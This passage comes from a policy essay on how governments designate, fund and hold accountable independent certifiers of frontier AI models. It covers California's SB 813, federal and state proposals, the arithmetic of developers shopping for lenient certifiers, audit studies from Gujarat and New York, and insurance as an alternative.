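The twelve biologists might do well here because they could show that they can measure how much a model helps with pathogens, and they could hire a security specialist for the rest. A large accounting firm on the register might fail if none of its staff had ever tested a model.

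The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Those procedures must consider six grounds:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
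- lapses in cybersecurity

The last ground is sensible because an IVO may hold details of a developer's weaknesses that criminals would want. A single wrong judgement is not a listed ground, but an IVO that repeatedly missed dangerous abilities could presumably lose its designation for incompetence.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes to the information in its application and changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the originals for five years. The report does not have to include the IVO's findings about any developer.

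The law sets no expiry date for a designation. An IVO that qualified in 2027 with methods suited to that year's models could still be designated in 2032 unless the agency suspended it or changed the criteria. The agency must review its criteria regularly. It could write a renewal date into them, and probably should, because testing methods go out of date quickly.

### How SB 813 lost its standards

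Senator Jerry McNerney's bill was originally far more ambitious. The table compares the versions described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) with the law that Newsom signed.

| | March 2025 | June 2026 | Signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects certifiers | The attorney general | A state commission would write the criteria, and an agency would designate | The Government Operations Agency |
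| Who decides what is safe enough | Each private certifier, in a plan the attorney general could not modify | The commission, through a minimum standard and an advanced one | Nobody in particular |
| What a developer gains | A defence against most claims for injury or property damage | No such defence | A fact that a court may consider |

In the 2025 version, the certifiers were private regulators called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each would propose a plan for certifying models and carry it out if the attorney general accepted it. A developer whose model was certified could use the certificate as a defence in many lawsuits. The certifiers would assess their own independence each year and report the results to the attorney general. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

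That combination was hard to defend because developers would have had a strong incentive to look for the certifier whose plan was easiest to satisfy, and people harmed by a certified model could have lost their claims as a result. The Judiciary Committee warned in its analysis that legal immunity discourages care. The bill did have some checks on certifiers that the final law lacks. Designations would have lapsed after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked one if technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete or if a certified model had caused significant harm.

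By June 2026 the defence had been removed and a seven-member commission added. The commission would have written a minimum standard for judging whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced standard for judging whether it substantially exceeded the minimum. Two developers assessed against the advanced standard would have faced roughly the same criteria. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That criticism is fair if the commission writes everything itself, but less fair if it relies on specialist working groups, which the committee's staff suggested as one remedy.

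McNerney removed the commission and its standards on 24 August, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that had opposed both. The amended bill also made clear that no company has to hire an IVO. Six days later, the state Senate accepted the changes by 37 votes to none.

### What California has left open

The final law requires the agency, "to the extent practicable", to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards in order to promote consistency, comparability and reliability. This should make certifiers' qualifications easier to compare, but it does little to make their findings comparable. Each IVO still proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the statute does not require IVOs to use the same harness, threshold for danger or level of access. The agency could make some of this a condition of designation. If it simply approves each applicant's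 methods individually, California will have several well-qualified certifiers whose results cannot be compared.

The law also tries to prevent duplicated work by letting organisations reuse audits that meet "substantially similar requirements". Mondaq expects this to help companies that have already paid for audits under NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, after an analysis of the gaps. But the clause applies to the requirements of the section on designating IVOs, so it might only let a certifier reuse evidence about itself. Even if it also covers audits of developers, someone must decide how similar the requirements need to be. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reasonably replace a review of who is responsible for what at a developer, but not a test of whether the developer's model can hack a hospital.

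It is also unclear whether an IVO must be a registered auditor. Mondaq describes designation as a tier on top of registration, and SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor. But under the same law, an IVO need not conduct compliance audits in order to register with the agency. Depending on the answer, a non-profit that only tests models would have to meet one set of rules or two.

The law sets no date for the first designation. The agency must also convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to discuss standards. It must then report the groups' findings to the legislature, but nothing requires it to turn them into a common test.

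The recommendations Newsom released in November would restore much of what the bill lost in August. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would set mandatory standards and that licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, one of four outside experts who advised on the report, has argued for years that governments should license private regulators and hold them to public goals. The proposal would at least create a common standard, although two IVOs could still turn it into different tests unless the state checked their procedures against it.

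### Federal licences and Connecticut's pilot

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would go beyond California by requiring very large developers to use an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. As the single national licensor, the department would see every applicant's plan and could refuse one whose tests were much easier than the others. California's agency will see its own applicants' plans but, unlike the department, has no duty to find every element of a plan adequate.

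A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, before the bill, gave the job to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Assembly committee's 2026 analysis, the centre would have set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, received audit results, published summaries of them and disciplined IVOs that broke the rules. Receiving the results is important because it lets a licensor notice when one certifier passes everybody, and California's annual reports will not give the state that information.

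The July bill's yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be useful because the market for assessors would be small. With about five developers in the top tier, there might be only five regular customers, and an IVO that lost one could have trouble staying in business. A licensor might hesitate to suspend a certifier if no other could take over its work, and the Accountability Office could warn Congress before that happened.

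Connecticut chose a smaller experiment, a pilot with up to five IVOs. With so few, officials could get to know each one's methods well, and early mistakes would affect few companies. But a good sixth applicant would have to wait, and the first five could gain a lasting advantage. Connecticut would learn the most by having two or three IVOs assess the same system independently. If each assessed a different client, the pilot would show whether IVOs can do the work but not whether their assessments agree.

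### Accreditation and mutual recognition

Most industries that rely on private certifiers use accreditors to approve them, rather than having governments license each one directly. The international standard ISO/IEC 17011 sets rules for accreditors. A certifier applies for accreditation in a defined scope, such as certifying management systems. The accreditor reviews the certifier's documents, visits its offices and usually watches its staff do a real assessment. People who took no part in that review then decide whether to accredit the certifier, and the accreditor publishes the name and scope of each certifier it accredits.

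Accreditation lasts at most five years, with on-site assessments no more than two years apart. The accreditor can narrow a certifier's scope instead of withdrawing its whole accreditation. A firm that handled security controls well but biology badly could lose its accreditation for biology alone. California's six grounds lead only to suspension or termination, at least in the text of the statute, so the agency might have to choose between overreacting and doing nothing.

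A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It would help a customer compare Schellman with a rival certifier. It was not written for people who test whether a model can attack a power station. The closest general standard for them is ISO/IEC 17025, which requires testing laboratories to validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty of their results and, where they can, check their performance against other laboratories. Much the same practices would have revealed the differences between the government institutes that tested Llama.

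Accreditors from different countries also inspect one another and, if satisfied, agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Singapore can then rely on a certifier accredited in the United States without investigating it from scratch. California and Illinois could likewise accept each other's approved certifiers after each state checks how the other selects them.

But mutual recognition only gives a buyer evidence that two certifiers are competent to apply a standard, and there still has to be a standard for them to apply. If one accreditor approved tests with safeguards on and another approved tests with safeguards off, mutual recognition would spread the confusion. An accreditor would also need assessors who understand frontier models, and many such people already work for developers or for the organisations it would be assessing.

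An accreditor could start from AEF-1, the testers' own standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a dedicated body to accredit and fund evaluators. Accreditation could begin with one narrow scope, perhaps cyber testing, where tasks are easier to score than in biology. That would give the accreditor some experience before anyone's right to release a model depended on its decisions.

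### Qualified evaluators in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice takes a lighter approach. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its most capable models, unless it can show that a new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential business information.

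These criteria are better suited to frontier testing than most of California's registration form. The biology laboratory would qualify to evaluate biological risks without needing expertise in cyberattacks. But the EU has no register of approved evaluators for these models. The developer decides which evaluators are qualified, and the AI Office can question the choice afterwards. One signatory might hire a team with years of experience, while another might hire a consultancy that has only recently started testing.

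A signatory that cannot find outside evaluators can also go without them, provided it started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, although a company could issue a call on terms that few evaluators would want. Publishing the terms would help outsiders distinguish a real shortage from an unattractive contract.

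The AI Act lets the European Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work carefully and objectively. Because the Commission makes these appointments, they should be more consistent across developers than companies' own choices of evaluators.

### A shortage of certifiers

A practical objection to all these schemes is that hardly anybody would qualify under them. Fathom told California legislators in 2025 that probably only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise, and that it was one of them. Several business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405.

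The Business Software Alliance had made a similar complaint about the 2025 version of AB 1405. In its analysis of that version, the Assembly committee replied that many firms already audited AI systems, largely because New York City had required audits of hiring software. This only partly answers the objection. A firm that checks hiring tools for racial bias has relevant experience in handling evidence and staying independent, but it would be of little use in testing how much a model can help with nerve agents.

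A firm licence requirement would probably create some supply of certifiers by giving testers a reason to hire and train staff, which they can hardly do on the hope that a law will pass. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators and support new ones with funding. The transition could still go badly. If a law required five developers to hire certifiers in the same year and only three certifiers were ready, they would have to rush or officials would have to lower their standards.

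Setting strict requirements for certifiers too early is also risky. The Business Software Alliance complains that SB 813 does not require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. Each requirement would be reassuring, but together they would currently exclude almost everyone. A new group with an excellent way of finding hidden abilities could not get the required experience without first qualifying.

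Fees could have the same effect. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees had to cover $5 million and only 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year. A consultancy could easily afford that, but a small non-profit could employ a researcher for the same amount. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it, so the state could charge small organisations less and make up the difference from its general budget.

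A better approach is to admit newcomers for the work they can demonstrate. The agency could give the biologists a provisional designation, have them test a model with a planted ability, and ask an established team to repeat part of their first real assessment. It should limit the designation to biology. The 2025 bill would have let a certifier write its plan for one part of the AI market but, as the Judiciary Committee's analysis noted, would not have stopped it from certifying models in the others.

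### One state at a time

The Business Software Alliance also argues that California should not have its own designation. It says companies sell the same software everywhere, so certifiers should follow international standards, and a state that writes its own criteria could diverge from those standards. The group considers SB 813 premature because California created a class of official verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need outside verification.

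A good deal of evidence supports the worry about fragmentation. Illinois will require an annual audit by someone who follows "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". California regulates the auditors without requiring the audits. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). A certifier working in all three states could easily face three sets of rules on its qualifications and independence, which would leave its small staff less time to examine models.

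The argument that California acted prematurely is weaker. In 2025, the alliance criticised AB 1405 partly because AI auditing had no robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. A year later, it objected to California creating part of that framework because there was no general requirement for audits. If both objections held, neither audits nor rules for auditors could come first. In its analysis of SB 813, the Assembly committee took the opposition to earlier audit bills as a sign that the missing framework was the main obstacle, so starting with the framework seems reasonable. Although OpenAI is a member of the alliance, it joined Anthropic in endorsing both California laws.

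International standards are the right long-term answer, but none yet covers frontier testing in enough detail to accredit anyone for it. In the meantime, states could reduce the damage by accepting one another's approvals. AB 1405 already does this for accountants, by extending their exemption to those licensed elsewhere who are entitled to practise in California. An accountant from Ohio can therefore benefit, but a biosecurity laboratory from Ohio would have to register. Once states have comparable criteria, those that want the best testers to work across the country could accept testers' out-of-state approvals in the same way.

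### Reviews by the government itself

Gottheimer would avoid much of this by having government agencies review models. His point about security clearances is strongest for nuclear and biological weapons, where the most important comparison may be with classified information. A government agency also doesn't depend on the developer for future contracts, and a law can give it access that no private certifier could negotiate.

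But government reviewers also have to be independent, and the independence of the main American candidate is in doubt. The federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. An administration that wants a popular American model released quickly, or dislikes the company that made it, could pressure its testers. The report contains no evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but a reviewer's independence is supposed to prevent that.

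Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, found that many details of the federal process for reviewing advanced AI remained confidential. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but it would still leave outsiders unable to compare the government's treatment of two developers. Private testing has the same problem when testers cannot publish.

Government and private review can be combined. An agency with clearances could run the few tests that require classified knowledge and give the certifier a short result, such as whether the model crosses a threshold. Private certifiers could examine the company's other safeguards and keep monitoring them after release, which would take far longer than Gottheimer's 30 or 60 days before release. The agency and the certifiers might also notice each other's mistakes.

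Testing by private bodies would still carry political risk, because the Commerce Department would license them under the FRONTIER Act and the White House could put pressure on the official who decides which testers may work. Fixed-term licences and published reasons for every refusal or suspension would make such pressure harder to hide.

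## Who chooses and pays the certifier

Under most of these schemes, officials approve certifiers, and the developer then picks one and pays its fees. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law and AI has republished, calls this a key design flaw, because certifiers who depend on developers for income have a reason to be lenient. But the arrangement is deliberate, because the people who first proposed licensing private certifiers for AI wanted developers to have a choice.

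### The case for competing certifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI quickly, and that standards industry writes for itself are not accountable to voters. They propose that a government set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy such oversight itself.

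In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, which concerns biological weapons, a government would appoint experts to license companies that test frontier models. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its testing justifies high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins. The company would choose its own methods. If it found a faster or cheaper way to uncover dangerous abilities, it would win clients, so investors would have a reason to fund better methods. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the same incentives or support.

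They also think such a market could work across borders. A private regulator could hold licences from several countries, so a developer could satisfy several governments by dealing with one regulator, even if those governments never agreed on common rules.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball thinks competition between certifiers would stop their rules from growing steadily longer and more expensive, and would let them try different methods or specialise in areas such as openly available models.

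Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which turned his idea into model legislation. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* covers a panel where Fathom presented a version that gives certified companies less than full protection. A court would presume that a certified company had taken extra care, but the other side could try to prove otherwise.

Fathom, which has probably done the most to promote a competitive market for verification, has since become more cautious about where competition belongs. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better.

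The argument about innovation is good, because methods for testing frontier models are immature and a single official certifier using a poor test harness would make the same errors for every developer. But Hadfield and Clark also claim that private regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because all of them would have to meet the government's target to keep their licences. This claim depends on whether the government can measure the results each regulator achieves.

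The government can compare certifiers of self-driving cars by their clients' accident records because accidents are common enough to count, but AI catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose each of a strict certifier's clients has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, while each of a lax certifier's clients has a 1% chance. If each certifier has two clients for five years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 99% for the strict certifier (0.999¹⁰) and 90% for the lax one (0.99¹⁰). Officials would therefore most likely see no catastrophes under either certifier, while developers would see that one was easier to deal with. The government would need another way to tell them apart, such as testing whether each certifier can find abilities deliberately planted in a model.

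### Shopping for a pass

Suppose there are five licensed certifiers, and each wrongly passes an unsafe system 10% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and a developer can keep its failures private. It goes from one certifier to the next until somebody passes the system. If e is each certifier's chance of wrongly passing it and n is the number of certifiers, then:

chance of at least one pass = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

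If each certifier has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system (e = 0.1) and the company tries five certifiers (n = 5), the system has about a 41% chance of getting a certificate, even if every certifier does honest work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so five attempts would cost at most $3 million, which is very little for a company that spends billions on development.

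A regulator could instead name two certifiers in advance and require both to pass the system. The chance that both wrongly pass an unsafe system is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But certifiers also wrongly fail safe systems. If each does so 10% of the time, the rule holds back 19% of safe systems (1 − 0.9²).

The table compares four rules using these error rates. The last column assumes that 20 of every 100 systems are unsafe and that developers of safe systems also keep trying when the rule allows it.

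| Rule | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems held back | Share of certified systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named certifier | 10% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Any one of five, with failures private | 41% | Almost none | 9.3% |
| Both of two named certifiers | 1% | 19% | 0.3% |
| At least two of three named certifiers | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The two-out-of-three rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single certifier. It is also the most expensive, because five developers would need fifteen assessments each round and very few teams can do them. For the most dangerous abilities, requiring two certifiers to agree may be worth the delays, since a developer can resubmit a safe system that was held back but may not be able to recall an unsafe one.

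These figures assume that the certifiers make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Two certifiers may follow the same developer's set-up guide, use the same public tasks, hire people who trained at the same companies, or rely on the same AI model to read their transcripts. Let ρ (rho) measure how far their mistakes coincide, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if both certifiers always miss the same systems. Then:

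chance that both wrongly pass = e² + ρe(1 − e)

If two certifiers each wrongly pass 10% of unsafe systems and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, both will pass an unsafe system 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If ρ is 1, both will pass it 10% of the time, so the second certifier adds a fee but doesn't catch any more unsafe systems.

If all five certifiers share methods and so miss exactly the same systems, a developer that fails with one will fail with the rest, and its chance of a wrongful pass stays at 10%. Shared methods therefore make both shopping around and a second opinion less useful. This is another reason to combine a small common core of tests with each certifier's own probes. A regulator that wants agreement from two certifiers should choose ones with different backgrounds, such as a research group and a security firm.

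A developer would probably identify a lenient certifier in advance rather than try each one in turn. Suppose four of the five certifiers wrongly pass unsafe systems 5% of the time and the fifth does so 40% of the time. The average is only 12%, but a developer that knows which certifier is lenient can go there first and have a 40% chance of getting an unsafe system passed on the first attempt, with no earlier failures to hide. It could identify the lenient certifier from published reports, former colleagues, or a first sales meeting.

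### Factories, cars and bonds

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

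Under the old system, auditors often charged less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some never took them. Independent teams measured pollution at the same plants and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The gap was especially large for particulate matter, for which auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to the Duflo and colleagues research summary.

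The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the experimental group and paid each auditor a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent teams repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. False passes fell by 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

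Some auditors in Gujarat worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants to which the researchers had assigned them. A licensing scheme for AI certifiers mainly tries to select good ones, but these auditors' honesty depended on who had hired them and whether anyone was checking their work.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, or the repeat measurements. They also tested doubling government inspections from about two to four a year. Their preliminary analysis, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found that inspectors cited more plants for violations, but that pollution did not fall significantly when penalties were still several steps away.

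*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied competition among car inspectors, using about 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Most of these facilities also repair cars, so a driver who gets an easy pass may bring them years of profitable work.

Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, increased leniency, but by less than the one before. New facilities responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. Competition also had a larger effect where the test was easier to manipulate. This last result is a bad sign for frontier AI, where a tester can honestly choose between several harnesses and several ways of counting a success.

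This study was observational, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the Gujarat trial. Facilities in crowded areas might see cleaner cars, for example, though Bennett and colleagues found that differences between vehicles were very unlikely to explain the pattern. They also found that leniency rose only when the neighbouring facilities were real rivals for the same customers. They mention a covert check in Salt Lake City in 2001, in which nearly 10% of facilities tested one car in place of another. A certifier of AI models should guard against the same kind of substitution by confirming that the developer releases the version it tested.

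Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2011 paper by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, which found that ratings went up and became less accurate when a third large rating agency entered the market. This case may be closer to frontier AI than the other two, since the raters were few, large and well known, and had reputations to protect.

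Hadfield and Clark also cite the failures of rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. They blame poor oversight, since the agencies had no formal government supervision and were shielded from liability for their errors. They may well be right, but Becker and Milbourn's result suggests that adding competitors would not have made up for the poor oversight.

### A market with five clients

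Frontier certifiers would have far fewer clients than any of these inspectors, perhaps only the five or so developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with two or three clients could hardly sustain competition, because each private regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some.

Even five clients would be few for a certifier. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a busy team would have lost about 7% of its work if one plant left, yet many auditors still reported what their clients wanted. If five certifiers shared five developers equally, each would have one client and would lose all its certification work if that client left. Research on bond ratings also suggests that this dependence matters. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid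 by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The finding about new facilities is also worrying, since nearly every frontier certifier would be new. The exact number of competitors is less likely to carry over, and the evidence from New York garages doesn't show how many AI certifiers would be too many.

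A small market has some advantages. Journalists and rival companies would probably notice if a developer changed certifiers a month before a launch. A certifier that passed a model later used in a major attack might also be put out of business by the publicity, whereas a garage that passes a car with illegal emissions almost never faces consequences. But this threat deters a certifier only to the extent that it believes an attack will happen and that people will trace it to the model.

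Another difference is that in Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks and get a reading close to the truth, whereas nobody can measure the adequacy of a safety framework that way. Assigning certifiers and paying them from a central fund would still remove a reason to please the developer, but it would be harder to prove that the certifiers' reports had become more accurate.

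Ball anticipated that developers might shop for a lenient certifier. In his scheme, if a certifier lost its licence for negligence, all its clients would lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. It also depends on developers knowing how strictly a certifier checks its other clients, which confidentiality rules might prevent. And if two of five leading developers shared a certifier, officials might hesitate to strip both of protection at once.

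### Letting someone else choose and pay

The most direct remedy is for a regulator or independent body to assign the certifier. In the arithmetic above, this alone would cut the chance of a wrongful pass from 41% to 10%, because the developer would get only one attempt. Duflo and colleagues recommended that Gujarat's regulator assign auditors at random every year and fix how they are paid. A fixed fee would also protect the developer, because a certifier it could not dismiss might otherwise charge whatever it liked.

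Random assignment works best when certifiers are interchangeable. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same kinds of pollution, but a laboratory that tests for biological risks cannot assess hacking risks. If only two teams can assess a risk, assigning them at random makes little difference, and both will soon know every developer. The body that makes the assignments could also come under political pressure, just as a licensor could.

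Assignment could also remove the incentive that Hadfield and Clark want to create. A certifier that gets the same amount of work however well it performs has little reason to invest in better methods. The assigning body could solve this by giving more work to certifiers that find more planted abilities or whose findings hold up when others repeat the tests. Certifiers would still compete, but to impress the assigning body rather than the developer. Developers should be able to object to a certifier that has a conflict of interest, but not to keep objecting until they get the one they want.

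Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that frontier companies contribute to a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company, which they say is in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. Fathom reports that Anthropic's June policy framework also calls for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

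Five contributions of $10 million would pay for at least 80 limited audits, even at the upper cost estimate, so money need not be the main obstacle. A developer that rents computing power could have much lower capital spending than one that builds data centres, and so contribute less even if its models were equally capable. A levy on total spending on AI development would be fairer.

Competitors that jointly fund and direct their own assessors may also face antitrust problems. Koivula and Tlaie would reduce this risk by having an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest the Frontier Model Forum get it started, but the Forum belongs to the companies the assessors would examine. As long as contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a finding can stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would require a law.

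A certifier would still depend on the developer for access, even if it were assigned or paid from a pooled fund. A law that assigns a certifier should therefore also say what access it gets. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for assessors to report interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. Both seem essential if the assessor cannot withdraw.

Developers could probably keep choosing their own certifiers for voluntary certificates on ordinary products, because business customers can stop asking for a certificate that turns out to be worthless. People who have never used a frontier model but could die in an attack it made possible do not have that option.

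### Disclosure, rotation and fee rules

If developers keep choosing their certifiers, the simplest protection is to make them disclose every certifier they engage, including those that gave unfavorable reports. In the example with five certifiers, someone who sees only the final pass would put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 9%. If they also knew that the first four certifiers had failed it, their estimate would rise above 99%, because a safe system would very rarely fail four times in a row.

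Disclosure would expose a developer that tries one certifier after another, but not one that already knows which certifier is lenient, because its record would show only one engagement and one pass. A developer could also sound out several certifiers informally and sign a contract only with the most encouraging one. A register could reduce this informal shopping by including any discussion in which the developer shared confidential information about the system. Some unfinished engagements would have innocent explanations, such as a scheduling problem, so both sides should be able to give their reasons.

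SB 813 does not go that far, because an IVO's annual report need not even list the developers that hired it.

Rotation limits how long a certifier can work for the same developer. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it and point to similar rules for companies listed in Britain. It should help with the gradual loss of independence that comes from working closely with the same people for years. But Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and its audits were still badly corrupted. If the developer picks the replacement, rotation gives it a regular chance to choose a more lenient certifier.

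Rotating certifiers would be expensive in frontier AI, because each new certifier would have to learn how the developer works and could repeat misunderstandings like METR's over an agent's name at OpenAI. With three qualified certifiers and five developers, every certifier would soon have worked for every developer. Rotating the person who leads the assessment while keeping some of the team might be a reasonable compromise.

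California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in amended form on 9 September, still lets developers pay their certifiers but bans fees that depend on the results. The AI Frontiers essay criticises letting developers pay their certifiers. It was written in August, before the signing, and says that SB 813 had failed.

The ban rightly rules out bonuses for favourable results, but it covers only the terms of the current contract. Suppose a certifier charges a developer $500,000 a year and expects to keep the work for another four years if the relationship goes well. A bad report could cost it $2 million in future fees, even though the developer must pay this year's fee regardless of the result. New York's garages faced the same temptation, because they mainly stood to lose future repair work.

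The law leaves California's Government Operations Agency some room to do more. Under the text on GovBuddy, the agency must consider how an IVO ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement, so it could, for example, limit the share of income an IVO gets from any one client. With a limit of 15%, an IVO that relied on assessment fees would need at least seven clients, more than the number of developers in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Small specialists that charged for their work therefore could not meet the limit, though large consultancies easily could because they have plenty of other business. A longer minimum contract, which a developer could not end early because of a bad report, would probably suit this market better.

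### Insurance instead of paid certifiers

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing this arrangement with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk may have to pay for the resulting harm, whereas a certifier that makes the same mistake might lose only some of its reputation.

Fire insurance is a well-known precedent. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes the insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's wooden houses often burned down. Besides paying for damage, the company encouraged people to build in brick and helped spread fire prevention methods. Dattani and Kvist have a commercial interest in the comparison because they helped to found AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate.

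An insurer in Philadelphia could learn from plenty of fires, but AI insurers have much less evidence. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that the industry lacks data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and that insurers are adding exclusions for AI to their policies. If a law required frontier developers to buy insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban their models. Some people might welcome a ban, but legislators should decide openly whether to impose one.

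Catastrophic losses are a harder problem. CSIS warns that the private market cannot absorb them when many occur together, as they could if thousands of companies relied on the same faulty model. An insurer also has no financial reason to reduce losses beyond its policy limit. With a limit of $1 billion, it would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. Frontier certifiers are mainly supposed to help prevent those larger disasters.

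CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance with shared industry funding and a cap on liability for nuclear accidents. That could make insurance available, but the more of the loss the government covers, the less an insurer gains from checking carefully.

Developers could shop for insurers, too. The insurer that most underestimates the risk can offer the lowest premium, and if disasters are rare, it may collect premiums for years before it discovers its mistake. Insurance regulators would have to make sure it could still pay claims.

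An insurer would also need somebody to examine the model. It might hire the same small group of testers, but they would then work for a client that loses money if they miss something. That would be an improvement for common losses such as fraud or data leaks, where insurers could gradually learn which tests predict claims. For catastrophic risks, insurance seems more useful as an addition to certifiers assigned by someone other than the developer. CSIS recommends both licensing IVOs and the federal backstop.

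## How a certifier's wrong judgement is found and answered for

A careless certifier could go unnoticed for decades, because its record looks perfect as long as nobody misuses the dangerous models it passes. Even a certifier that does everything properly can see a client's model used in an attack, since very good testing still misses things.

In the earlier example of a strict and a lax certifier, each client of the strict one had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each client of the lax one had a 1% chance. An official who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular certifier is lax might watch one of its clients for a year. If there is no catastrophe, the official's estimate should fall only to about 19.9%, so a year without one is very weak evidence that the certifier is strict. If there is a catastrophe, the estimate should rise to about 71%, which still leaves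 about a 29% chance that the certifier is strict.

### Outcomes and work

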